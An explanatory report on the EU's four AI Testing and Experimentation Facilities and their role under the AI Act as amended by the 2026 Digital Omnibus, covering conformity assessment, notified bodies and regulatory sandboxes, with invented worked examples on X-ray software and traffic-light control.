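# EU AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities under the AI Act: conformity assessment and regulatory sandboxes

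## What the facilities are and what the AI Act says about them

The Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) are four European networks of test sites where companies try out artificial intelligence products before selling them. Each network serves one sector: farming and food, health care, manufacturing, or cities. The European Union and its member states share the cost, and the EU's part comes from the Digital Europe Programme, its fund for spreading digital technology. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, names the facilities as a source of technical help for companies and for the organisations that check products. It gives them no authority to approve anything, so the value of a test depends on how companies, assessors and public authorities can use the result.

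### Test sites for products that have left the laboratory

The European Commission defines a TEF as a specialised large-scale reference site, part physical and part virtual, where any technology provider in Europe can test AI software or hardware in real-world conditions. Typical sites are hospitals and experimental farms. Specialists there help providers integrate, test, validate and demonstrate their products.

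The products that a TEF takes must be at technology readiness levels 6 to 8, which means they already work in the laboratory but are not yet in routine use. The scale runs from 1, where researchers have observed only a basic principle, to 9, where a finished system has been shown to work in ordinary operation. At level 6, the developers have demonstrated the technology in surroundings that resemble the intended ones. At level 7, a prototype works in the operational setting, and at level 8, the system is complete and has passed its qualification tests.

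The Berlin university hospital Charité reprints the Commission's questions and answers on the scheme in *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, which describes how a network is organised. One consortium runs each sector's TEF, which consists of nodes that offer the full service and sometimes satellites, which are smaller sites such as test farms. Every node must offer physical and remote access and serve providers from all member states and associated countries on equal terms. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) pay nothing or a reduced price while the EU grant lasts, and larger firms pay according to a price list. Users keep the intellectual property they create during a test.

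Of the Commission's short descriptions of the four networks, only the one for TEF-Health mentions regulation. TEF-Health helps developers of medical AI and robots validate their products in clinical use, check their safety and meet legal requirements. agrifoodTEF tests AI and robots for agriculture and food production. AI-MATTERS does the same for manufacturing and industrial robotics, in realistic production environments. CitCom.ai offers test environments in cities, for uses that include energy, mobility and urban services.

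The networks started work in 2023. The Commission, the member states and 128 partners launched them in Copenhagen on 27 June 2023, with EUR 110 million of EU money over five years, according to the Commission's notice *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions for healthcare, food, industry* (2023). An earlier announcement, *Final online information and matchmaking day for Digital Europe Programme (DIGITAL) calls* (2022), gives the planned split as EUR 30 million each for agri-food, health care and manufacturing, and EUR 20 million for cities. National and other funds roughly double each share, which explains why the Commission now quotes budgets of EUR 40 to 60 million per network and over EUR 220 million in total. Since the five-year grants started in 2023, they should end between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, about when the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems begin.

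A separate project, CoordinaTEF, coordinates the four networks. Its main task, according to the profile *CoordinaTEF* by Adra, the European association for AI, data and robotics, is to spot problems the networks share and help solve them jointly, which avoids duplicated work. It also runs a common helpdesk. CoordinaTEF's *Europe’s AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities at the European AI Innovation Month* (2026) announced a meeting of all four networks for 18 November 2026, with their long-term sustainability on the agenda.

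At the launch, a press release from FIWARE, an open-source software foundation, likened the facilities to Euro NCAP, the programme that crash-tests new cars. The comparison is partly right, since neither a Euro NCAP rating nor a TEF report decides whether a product may go on sale. The Commission says that TEFs "should not be seen as replacing certification bodies". But Euro NCAP publishes its ratings, whereas a TEF tests at the developer's request and, at least under TEF-Health's terms, the results stay with the developer.

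### One product under the AI Act

Suppose a start-up develops software that reads chest X-rays and alerts a radiologist to a possible collapsed lung, and sells it under its own name. The start-up is then the **provider** as defined in Article 3 of the original Act, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* reproduces.

The software is a **high-risk AI system** because it is a medical device and EU law on medical devices requires an independent assessment before software of this kind goes on sale. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. Annex III lists uses that also make a system high-risk, with some exceptions, whether or not it belongs to a regulated product. These uses include screening job applicants and identifying people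 remotely by their faces.

A high-risk system must meet technical requirements in areas such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. **Conformity assessment** is the process of showing that it does. For the X-ray software, the start-up follows the ordinary medical-device procedure, which incorporates the AI Act's requirements. A **notified body**, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, carries out the third-party assessment.

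The start-up can more easily show that its system complies by building to a **harmonised standard**, a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Meeting such a standard creates a **presumption of conformity**, which means the law treats the system as meeting the requirements the standard covers. A good test result from a TEF does not create this presumption.

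If the start-up is unsure how the rules apply to its software, it can ask to join an **AI regulatory sandbox**. A **competent authority**, the public body that supervises compliance with the Act, oversees the development or testing of an innovative system in the sandbox for a limited time. The start-up and the authority first agree on a **sandbox plan** that sets out the project's aims, conditions, timetable and methods. At the end, the authority issues **written proof** of the activities completed and an **exit report** on the results and lessons.

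TEF-Health could help the start-up on either path. It might run the software on images from several hospitals with different scanners, count the missed cases and false alarms, and write a report on the method and results. The start-up could then include the report in its technical documentation or use it in a sandbox project. The notified body would still decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

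A factory robot would be a more complicated example. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI ("the Omnibus"), formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Among other changes, it moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, a list of product laws to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation. Much of what AI-MATTERS tests, and probably some of agrifoodTEF's field robots, will therefore be subject to the AI Act's requirements through machinery law.

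### Three recitals and their verbs

Most of the Act's text about the facilities is in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before Article 1 that give the legislators' reasons. Recital 139 lists TEFs among the actors that authorities "could" involve in sandboxes. Recitals 145, 147 and 148 go further in the text from the Council of the EU, and the Omnibus did not change them.

Recital 145 directly addresses the facilities, together with the AI-on-demand platform (an online marketplace for AI tools and data) and the European Digital Innovation Hubs. Under the recital, all three "should contribute to the implementation of this Regulation" in order to reduce the risks that come from a lack of expertise in the market and to make compliance easier for providers, especially SMEs, and for notified bodies. They "are able to provide in particular technical and scientific support" to both providers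 and notified bodies.

"Are able to" is weaker than "should" because it describes a capacity rather than an expectation. The legislators assumed that the facilities have the skills, but left open when and for whom they would use them. They also limited the support to each facility's own mission and field of competence. This limit matters for software that screens job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness, which is high-risk under Annex III but does not obviously fit any of the four sectors.

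Under recital 147, it is "appropriate" for the Commission to facilitate access to the facilities, "to the extent possible", for bodies and laboratories that help to assess products under other EU laws. The recital's main example is medical devices, where these bodies include expert panels, expert laboratories and reference laboratories. A reference laboratory that had to examine the X-ray software might want to use TEF-Health's equipment. The recital's wording is the most cautious of the three, and it creates no right of access for the laboratory and no obligation for the facility.

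Recital 148 concerns the EU's own expertise, which the Commission's AI Office has the mission to develop. This work "should also include making use of existing resources", in particular through synergies with related initiatives such as EuroHPC (the EU's supercomputing partnership) and the TEFs. The legislators again used "should", without specifying who has to act or what form the synergies would take, which could range from shared staff to an annual meeting.

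Only recital 148 ties the facilities to the Digital Europe Programme. Recital 145 covers those that the Commission and the member states have established "at Union or national level", so it could also include national sites and new facilities. One of these may be the energy-sector facility, for which the EU opened a separate call under its research programme, according to CORDIS's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facility (TEF) for the energy sector*. The Union AI testing support structures of *Recital 152* and Article 84, which test AI for enforcement authorities, are legally distinct from all these facilities.

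None of this wording creates a duty or a power, because only the articles of an EU regulation can do that. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, explains that recitals do not bind on their own, but that courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. If TEF-Health turned the start-up away, the start-up could not enforce recital 145 against it. The facility's obligation to offer open access comes from the conditions of its EU funding. If TEF-Health issued a "certificate of conformity", it would have no legal effect, since only designated bodies may carry out third-party assessments under the Act.

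Article 58, on the running of sandboxes, brings the facilities into the binding text. According to the European Commission's *Article 58*, the Commission's detailed rules must ensure that sandboxes facilitate the facilities' involvement, and participants must be told about their services where relevant. The article does not specify what a facility would do in a sandbox. An authority could reasonably turn to recital 145, which refers to "technical and scientific support", because a recital can still settle a doubt about what an article means.

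### Telling a facility apart from its neighbours

The names of TEFs, sandboxes and hubs are easy to confuse, and the Commission has described all three as parts of one ecosystem. Its paper *A brief guide about the European AI innovation ecosystem* (2025) distinguishes sandboxes from TEFs by the presence of public authorities. A sandbox offers legal guidance under their supervision, while a TEF is a permanent site that offers technical support. A TEF can also help an authority set up a sandbox.

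European Digital Innovation Hubs (EDIHs) are regional centres that help firms and public bodies adopt digital technology. According to the guide, there are 169 hubs, while TEFs have sites in 16 member states. Hubs and TEFs differ mainly in their customers. A hub lets a hospital try a mature product before buying it, while a TEF works with the company still getting the product ready.

| | Who runs it | What it supplies | Legal effect of its output |
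|---|---|---|---|
| **TEF** | One consortium per sector, including research, industry and public bodies | Test sites, equipment, data and technical help for near-market AI | None of its own; a test report can serve as evidence |
| **AI regulatory sandbox** | A competent authority | Supervision and legal guidance during development or testing | Written proof and an exit report, which notified bodies and authorities must take positively into account; no certificate |
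| **Notified body** | An independent organisation that a national authority has designated | Third-party conformity assessment | A certificate, which the provider needs before sale where the law requires a third party |
| **EDIH** | A regional team or consortium | Advice, training, help with finding funds, and trials before purchase | None |

### The timetable after the Omnibus

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the dates that matter most to the facilities' customers. Its preamble blames late standards and the late establishment of national authorities. Three deadlines now apply:

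- By **2 August 2027**, every member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox in operation, alone or jointly with others. The original date was 2 August 2026, and some official guides still give it.
- From **2 December 2027**, the duties for high-risk systems under Annex III apply. They were due on 2 August 2026.
- From **2 August 2028**, the duties for high-risk systems under Annex I apply, a year later than first planned. European Parliament Research in *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, treats this as the day on which the Act takes full effect.

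The X-ray software falls under the last date. If the start-up lawfully sells a first unit before then, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Developers revise AI software often, so this exemption may not last long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, providers of Annex III systems will have four months before their duties begin. Article 58 envisages up to three months for the authority to answer an application, so a provider there could have about one month of supervised testing before it must comply.

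## Support for conformity assessment, notified bodies and standards

A provider facing one of these dates must first find out which conformity assessment its system needs, because that determines who will read a facility's test report. Article 43 offers three routes, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows their current form.

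### Three routes and where a test report enters

For most uses listed in Annex III, including the screening of job applicants, the provider assesses its own compliance through the internal control procedure in Annex VI, without a notified body. The provider checks its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. It then compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and confirms that it developed the system as documented. A TEF report becomes part of this documentation and may record the only outside examination of the system before sale. Market surveillance authorities, which police products already on the market, can ask for the documentation later.

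Stricter rules apply to biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission may adopt when standards are missing. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied only part of a standard, a notified body must assess the quality management system and the documentation under Annex VII. The notified body can demand more evidence or tests, and it runs its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It may therefore accept a TEF report, question it or repeat the tests.

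The third route is for products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as the start-up's X-ray software. The start-up compiles one set of technical documentation for both medical-device law and the AI Act. The notified body has the same powers under Annex VII to ask for further tests. A product that falls under both Section A and Annex III also takes this route.

Some product laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that adding high-risk AI to a product does not remove this option. To use it, the manufacturer must also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements, and a good test result cannot substitute for a missing standard.

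### What the facilities offer and what they can measure

In the best-documented compliance service, RISE, a Swedish research institute and partner in CitCom.ai, assessed the risk class of an AI system without taking any measurements. Gimic, which made the system, uses cameras and AI models to look for defects in parts such as gears. Gimic filled in a form about the system and attended a workshop, and RISE then wrote a report classifying the system and recommending next steps. RISE found that the system was low-risk, but that the risk level could rise if Gimic sold it for critical infrastructure or as part of a safety system.

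The Omnibus has since made that distinction explicit. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

CitCom.ai and agrifoodTEF now offer a similar service jointly. According to agrifoodTEF's *Roadmap for AI Act Risk Level Classification*, the service establishes the customer's role under the Act, gives a preliminary risk class and identifies gaps in compliance. It also provides a testing plan and, if the classification remains unclear, material for a legal expert. For a small company, this may be more useful than a laboratory test, since a wrong classification would misdirect all its later work.

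Other services match the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15 more closely. CitCom.ai's home page, *What is CitCom.ai?*, lists data quality checks, which relate to Article 10. agrifoodTEF describes tests of robustness, safety and transparency, which relate to Articles 15, 9 and 13 respectively. The table shows the extent to which each requirement can be measured.

| Requirement | What a test site can measure | What remains open |
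|---|---|---|
| **Risk management** (Article 9) | How often a known hazard occurs, and whether a safeguard reduces it | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| **Data** (Article 10) | Errors and gaps in a data set, and how well it matches local conditions | How the provider collected its training data, unless it opens its records |
| **Technical documentation** (Article 11) | Nothing directly, though test reports form part of the file | Whether the whole file is complete and true |
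| **Logging** (Article 12) | Whether the system records events, including faults that testers stage | Whether anyone reviews the logs after sale |
| **Transparency** (Article 13) | Whether users understand the instructions and read the output correctly | Whether the instructions mention every known limitation |
| **Human oversight** (Article 14) | How often users accept a wrong output, and how quickly they can stop the system | Staffing and habits at each customer's site |
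| **Accuracy** (Article 15) | Error rates on a defined set of cases | Which error rate is appropriate |
| **Robustness** (Article 15) | Performance with poor inputs, faults or changed surroundings | Conditions that the testers did not foresee |
| **Cybersecurity** (Article 15) | Resistance to chosen attacks, such as manipulated inputs | Attacks that nobody has tried yet |

A test is more useful if the provider plans it early, because Article 9 requires providers to test before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have already defined. A start-up that comes to a facility without a threshold can still learn a great deal about its product, but it cannot show afterwards that the product passed.

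Under Article 42, a system is presumed to meet one part of the data requirements if its provider has trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting in which it is intended to be used. A TEF with access to several hospitals or farms could help a provider meet the testing half of this condition, but the provider would still have to show that the training data reflect that setting.

The Omnibus lets providers process special categories of personal data, including health data, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. On its face, this stops a provider from using the permission to pass patient records to a TEF for a bias test. The facility would need another legal basis, or it could run the software on data that its own hospitals may lawfully use.

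Tests in live use also need more preparation than tests on stored data. The Act generally exempts testing before sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such testing outside a sandbox under a real-world testing plan and other safeguards. The Omnibus extended this option from Annex III systems to products under Section A of Annex I. A trial of the X-ray software on arriving patients could therefore take place under Article 60, although the existing rules on testing medical devices would still apply.

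### A worked example: 94% at one hospital, 86% at another

The following figures are invented. TEF-Health runs the start-up's software on stored X-rays from two hospitals, all showing a collapsed lung that specialists have confirmed. The software detects 376 of 400 cases at hospital A and 172 of 200 at hospital B.

A different sample of patients would have given slightly different rates. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if the facility repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. For a detection rate *p* among *n* cases, a common approximation is

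*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For hospital A, the square root of 0.94 × 0.06 / 400 is about 0.012, which gives a margin of 2.3 percentage points. For hospital B, the square root of 0.86 × 0.14 / 200 is about 0.025, which gives a margin of 4.8 points.

| | Cases | Detected | Missed | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital A** | 400 | 376 | 24 | 94% | 91.7% to 96.3% |
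| **Hospital B** | 200 | 172 | 28 | 86% | 81.2% to 90.8% |

The 8-point gap between the hospitals (95% interval about 2.7 to 13.3 points) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the start-up reported only the combined rate of 91.3%, it would hide that the software misses 14% of cases at hospital B and 6% at hospital A.

The technical documentation should contain the signed and dated test report, with the software version, the origin of the images, how specialists confirmed the diagnoses, and the metric and threshold chosen in advance. The report should give the results for each hospital and analyse the 52 missed cases. The lower rate also matters for the instructions for use, which must state the expected accuracy and any known circumstances that affect it. If older scanners at hospital B prove to be the cause, its radiologists need to know.

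The test alone cannot establish that cause, because Hospital B may have different scanners, sicker patients or specialists who recognise smaller collapses. Every image showed a collapsed lung, so the test also does not measure false alarms, and software that raised an alert for every X-ray would have scored 100%. To measure false alarms, the facility would have to add images without a collapsed lung.

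Whether 86% is acceptable is also undecided. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an acceptable remaining risk, but sets no number. The answer depends on how hospitals use the software. If radiologists read every image and the alerts only change the order, they still see a missed case in its normal turn. If they rely on the software to rule out a collapsed lung, a patient whose case it misses may go untreated.

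The start-up makes the first decision by setting the threshold. If it had required a detection rate of at least 85% at each hospital, the software would pass. If it had required the lower end of each interval to reach 85%, the software would fail at hospital B and would need about 4,600 cases to pass at the same detection rate. The notified body then examines whether the threshold and the remaining risk are justified, and can refuse the certificate. TEF-Health can explain the figures to both but has no say in the outcome.

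### Helping a notified body without compromising it

A facility could provide the technical support described in recital 145 by training a notified body's staff, developing test methods with the body or giving it access to equipment. It could not supply all the competence a notified body lacks, because Article 31 requires the body to have enough in-house expertise to evaluate work that others do for it.

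A notified body may also subcontract specific tasks, such as a robustness test, if the provider agrees. It remains fully responsible for the work and must inform the authority that oversees it. The subcontractor must meet the same requirements as the notified body, including independence from the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system.

Independence is the hardest condition for a TEF to meet. Article 31 bars assessors from direct involvement in the design, development, marketing or use of high-risk AI systems, and from consultancy that might conflict with their independence. CitCom.ai offers product optimisation alongside testing, and its 32 partners include companies. If a facility had helped the start-up improve its X-ray software, it probably could not test the same software for the notified body. A strict reading might exclude any partner that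 helps develop high-risk systems, even for other customers.

The same problem would arise if a TEF partner were itself a notified body or belonged to the same group as one. The partner would have to keep advice and assessment apart, and a separate department might not be enough, because the ban covers the assessment body and its top management as well as the staff who do the assessment. A provider can look up its assessor in the Commission's public list of notified bodies and compare the entry with the facility's list of partners.

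Accreditation shows whether a laboratory is competent. A national accreditation body checks a testing laboratory's methods, equipment and staff, usually against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. The AI Act does not require providers to use an accredited laboratory for their own tests, but a notified body should find a report easier to trust if the laboratory's accreditation covers the particular test. Accreditation for measuring electrical safety, for example, does not show that a laboratory can measure the accuracy of diagnostic software.

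### More assessors, and a different law for machines

The Omnibus is meant to increase the number of notified bodies available for AI. An organisation that wants to assess both medical devices and the AI in them can submit one application and undergo one assessment, where the product law provides for this. Its designation under the AI Act then covers every Section A product law for which it is designated.

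Bodies already notified under a Section A law may also temporarily assess compliance with the AI requirements, as long as their original notification included checks of their independence and competence. According to the recitals, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The duties for Annex I products begin on 2 August 2028, about six months after the temporary power is due to end. A notified body that applied for designation on the last day might still be waiting for it when the start-up needs a certificate. The start-up should ask its notified body when it will apply, preferably before planning tests around that body's expectations.

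It should also ask which systems the designation will cover. The Omnibus introduced codes to specify this. The X-ray software would need a body with code AIP 0111, for medical devices, and probably AIH 0204, for AI that processes images and video. A body without the second code might know the medical rules well but not be designated for this type of AI.

For clients of AI-MATTERS, the AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation are not yet final. They must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. A robot maker can start testing for accuracy, robustness and human oversight now, but may have to adjust its documentation later.

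Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, a machine that meets the AI Act's harmonised standards is presumed to conform to machinery law. The new Article 60a lets member states decide whether to allow real-world testing outside sandboxes for machinery and other Section B products. A country that allows it must adopt a framework with a mandatory testing plan. A field robot might therefore be able to undergo such a test at one agrifoodTEF site but not at another in a different country.

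Requirements for medical-device makers may also change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give people the same level of protection as the AI Act, so that the Act's overlapping requirements can be limited. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the procedures under product law and the AI Act. A facility that sells a compliance roadmap today will need to update it after both steps.

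### Testing without an agreed standard

JTC 21, a joint technical committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is developing the harmonised standards for AI. The standards were still late when the EU adopted the Omnibus in July 2026. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and a product law together.

If a published standard prescribed how to measure the accuracy of diagnostic software, a start-up could ask TEF-Health to follow that method. It could then use the report to show that it had met the standard and so gain the presumption of conformity. Without a standard, the start-up must justify its choice of images, metric and threshold, and the notified body may reasonably prefer others. Two facilities could also test the same product in different ways and produce results that are not comparable.

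TEFs could help close this gap by contributing test methods and data on how much results vary between sites. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with relevant organisations, which could include TEFs, although the article does not mention them. The Commission has assigned standards work more explicitly to a separate pilot project for testing AI on behalf of authorities.

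Gate21 leads work within the TEFs on an independent assessment label. *What is CitCom.ai?* presents the label as useful where formal certification cannot keep pace. It might help a city compare suppliers, but it would create no presumption of conformity, and a buyer could easily mistake it for a certificate.

### The separate test bodies under Article 84

The authorities that enforce the Act will need tests too, for example when they suspect that a product already on sale is unsafe. *Article 84* requires the European Commission to designate one or more Union AI testing support structures. Their tasks include testing products for market surveillance authorities, developing new methods of analysis and giving technical advice.

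These structures differ from TEFs mainly in whom they serve. A TEF works for providers that want to improve or document their products before sale, whereas an Article 84 structure works solely for public authorities, so the start-up could not book a test there. The structure's results could lead an authority to order a product off the market.

In February 2024, the European Commission opened a call for a EUR 1.5 million pilot project to prepare the structures. The project was to produce a validated set of test procedures, training material for authorities and recommendations for a permanent arrangement. It also had to contribute to JTC 21's standards for verifying high-risk systems and build on existing initiatives, including the TEFs. The budget was small compared with that of any TEF network, but the pilot only had to design and try out a service.

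The Commission does not appear to have designated a structure for AI so far, but it has used the underlying EU law on market surveillance for other products. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1481* (2026) made a Greek state laboratory the Union testing facility for textiles, with a review every five years. A later Commission call, *Personal protective equipment (PPE) and Pyrotechnic Articles and Explosives for Civil Uses*, was open until 16 October 2026 and covered only the products in its title.

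The textiles decision also indicates who might qualify under Article 84 of the AI Act. It followed a procedure for selecting member states' public testing facilities through an open call. If the Commission used the same procedure for AI, a whole TEF consortium would probably not be eligible, but a public laboratory within one might be. That laboratory would have to separate its work for authorities from its work for companies. Otherwise, it might have to test for an authority a product that it had helped bring to market.

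## Technical work inside AI regulatory sandboxes

A provider that is unsure how the AI Act applies to its system can have the system tested in a sandbox instead of booking a facility on its own. Articles 57 to 59 of the Act, as amended by the Omnibus, set out how the provider's legal position differs in a sandbox, even though the measurements may be identical.

### What a sandbox offers a provider

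To meet the August 2027 deadline for a national sandbox, a member state can build its own or share one with other countries. It can also join an existing sandbox if that gives its providers equivalent coverage. Regional and local authorities may add more, and the European Data Protection Supervisor may run one for EU institutions.

The Omnibus also allows the Commission's AI Office to set up a sandbox at Union level. The Commission had proposed one from 2028, according to a document from the Council of the EU, but the adopted text sets no date and makes the sandbox optional. Few TEF customers would qualify, because the sandbox would cover only AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose AI model. The second group excludes products under Annex I, such as the X-ray software, and AI for critical infrastructure,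 such as traffic control.

Since the Omnibus, Article 57 of the EU AI Act has required each project to have appropriate safeguards and, if it includes a live trial, a real-world testing plan within the sandbox plan. The authority can suspend the tests, or the provider's participation, if it finds significant risks and no effective way to mitigate them.

Article 57(12) protects the provider from fines under the AI Act as long as it keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. If another authority actively supervised the system and gave guidance on the law it enforces, such as data protection law, the provider is also protected from fines under that law. Most of the Act's duties begin only at sale, so during the project this protection matters mainly in live trials. The article does not specify whether the protection continues after the provider leaves the sandbox.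 The protection does not cover damages, so the provider remains liable if a test injures someone.

Under Article 57(7), the authority must also issue the exit report and, on request, the written proof. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take both "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". A notified body might therefore skip a test that the authority has already supervised, but it does not have to.

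Article 59, which the Omnibus left unchanged, lets participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The project must serve a substantial public interest in an area such as public health, energy, transport safety or public services. The provider must need the data to meet one of the Act's technical requirements and be unable to meet it with anonymised or synthetic data. It must keep the data in an isolated environment under its own control and delete them afterwards. A facility that processes such data on its own servers would need an arrangement that leaves the provider in control.

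### Where the rules place the facilities

Article 58 mentions TEFs twice. Under Article 58(2)(f), the Commission's detailed rules must ensure that sandboxes "facilitate the involvement of other relevant actors within the AI ecosystem", with TEFs among the examples. Under Article 58(3), prospective providers in a sandbox "shall be directed, where relevant," to several services, including TEFs. Both passages still apply. The European Commission's online version of the article still shows the wording from before the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which changed only the article's first paragraph.

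The European Commission first published the detailed rules as a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025). Under Article 4(5) of the draft, which was firmer than the Act, authorities "shall cooperate with and facilitate the involvement of" TEFs and similar bodies. The draft also required authorities to use existing EU and national infrastructure, which could include supervising sandbox projects carried out at a facility.

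The Commission adopted the rules on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487 ("the sandbox regulation"). Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian page on EU law, reproduces the final recitals. These differ from the draft in several ways that matter to facilities.

| | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted recitals of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation with TEFs** | Authorities should ensure it (recital 16) | Authorities should ensure it "as appropriate" (recital 18) |
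| **Test infrastructure** | Authorities should make good use of what exists | The same, and they are encouraged to offer test infrastructure or refer participants to it (recital 18) |
| **Lack of a place to test** | Not mentioned | Can count in favour of an application (recital 14) |
| **Notified bodies** | Dialogue with one during the project is encouraged (recital 19) | They may be involved, but this should not compromise their tasks or duties (recital 18) |
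| **Leaving the sandbox** | No presumption of conformity and no approval to sell (recital 19) | The same, but notified bodies and market surveillance authorities should take the written proof and exit report positively into account (recital 20) |

The words "as appropriate" give authorities more room to leave a facility out. But recitals are not binding, so the strength of the duty depends on the regulation's articles. If the final version of Article 4(5) contains the same qualification, an authority could decide that a purely legal question does not require a test site. Even then, a TEF has a good argument for being involved, based on the recitals on infrastructure. An authority without its own hospital or test street can satisfy those recitals by referring the provider to a facility.

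### A traffic-control system from application to exit report

In a hypothetical case, a small company has developed AI that sets traffic lights from camera images, and a city wants to use it. A fault could leave pedestrians too little time to cross, so the system is a safety component in road traffic and therefore high-risk under Annex III. If the AI fails, an operator in the city's control room has to take over. The company does not know whether this arrangement meets the Act's requirement for human oversight.

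The company applies to the national sandbox with the city as its partner. The authority checks that the system is not yet on the market. Under the draft's criteria, it then considers why the company needs a sandbox, what others could learn from the project, and how useful, mature and innovative the proposal is. It must decide within three months. CitCom.ai can help the company describe the test and confirm that a suitable site is available, but it has no say in the selection.

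Next, the company and the authority agree on the sandbox plan. The plan lists human oversight and robustness as the requirements to examine, and sets an end date and a procedure for serious incidents. Because the cameras film people, the authority involves the data protection authority. CitCom.ai proposes that its engineers stage 200 camera and network faults and measure how quickly operators take over. The company sets the threshold that operators must take over within ten seconds in 95% of faults, and the authority accepts it for the project.

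The plan or an accompanying contract should also state who pays for the facility's work and which details the company considers confidential. Sandbox access is free for small companies, apart from exceptional costs, but the rules are unclear about who pays the facility. Under the draft, the authority could presume that it may disclose anything in the plan not marked confidential, whereas a customer that books a TEF directly would normally expect to keep its results private.

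CitCom.ai then runs the test in a simulated control room. In the first round, the operators take over in time in 184 of 200 cases (92%), and the system fails the test. Most of the 16 late responses occur when two alarms sound at once. The company redesigns the alarm display, and CitCom.ai repeats the test with 200 new faults. The operators take over in time in 196 of them (98%).

The authority supervises the work and answers the legal questions. It might advise that a ten-second response time is too long at a junction next to a school, or that the instructions for use must warn about simultaneous alarms. CitCom.ai can supply the response times that this advice depends on, but only the authority's guidance counts towards protection from fines.

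The project ends with a trial at two real junctions. The authority and the company agree on the terms and safeguards, such as having an operator watch each junction throughout. CitCom.ai installs the measuring equipment and records every intervention. If something goes wrong, its staff can switch the lights back to their normal programme, as the plan provides. The authority alone decides whether to suspend the trial.

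Afterwards, CitCom.ai writes a test report that includes the failed first round. The authority compares the work with the plan's objectives and issues a written proof and an exit report. Under the draft, the written proof lists the activities and the legal requirements examined, and states whether the project was completed. The exit report adds the legal issues and how they were resolved, any serious incidents and the lessons for similar cases. The draft also requires the authority to deliver the exit report within two months of the project's end.

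The traffic company gains less from these documents than the X-ray start-up would. Like providers of most Annex III systems, it assesses its own compliance, so the exit report can't shorten a notified body's assessment. The report becomes useful if a market surveillance authority later questions the system. The start-up could benefit before its product goes on sale, because its notified body would have to take the report into account.

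### The same test without an authority

If the company booked the same test directly with CitCom.ai instead of going through the sandbox, the facility would stage the same faults and get the same results of 92% and 98%. The technical evidence would be just as good, but the company would miss out on most of the sandbox's legal benefits.

| | In the sandbox | At the facility alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Test report** | Part of the technical documentation | Part of the technical documentation |
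| **Official documents** | Written proof and exit report, which authorities and notified bodies must take positively into account | None |
| **Fines under the AI Act** | Protection, if the company keeps to the plan and follows guidance in good faith | No protection |
| **Fines under data protection law** | Protection, if the data protection authority actively supervised the system and gave guidance | No protection |
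| **Reuse of old camera recordings** | Possible under Article 59 | Needs another basis in data protection law |
| **Effect in other EU countries** | Participation has the same legal effects everywhere | No official status to recognise |
| **Liability for damage** | Remains with the company | Remains with the company |

This company could benefit most from reusing the old recordings. If the city filmed its junctions to count vehicles, Article 59 might allow the company to train and test its system on that footage in a sandbox, because the article covers transport safety. Without a sandbox, the company might have to blur faces and number plates or film new footage under another legal basis.

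The junction trial could still go ahead under Article 60, but the market surveillance authority would first have to approve the testing plan. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The trial may last up to six months and can be extended once for up to another six.

Article 60 also generally requires participants' informed consent. The EU AI Act defines a "subject" as a natural person who participates in real-world testing, but it is unclear whether this includes someone who just drives through the junction. If it does, the company could hardly obtain everyone's consent. In a sandbox, the company could settle the question with the authority before the trial, when they agree on the safeguards under Article 58(4).

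Some TEF customers cannot yet use a sandbox. Articles 57 to 59 of the EU AI Act apply to Section B products, such as cars and machinery, only where the relevant product law already contains the AI requirements. Until the Machinery Regulation contains them, a robot maker working with AI-MATTERS has to rely on the national testing frameworks that Article 60a allows.

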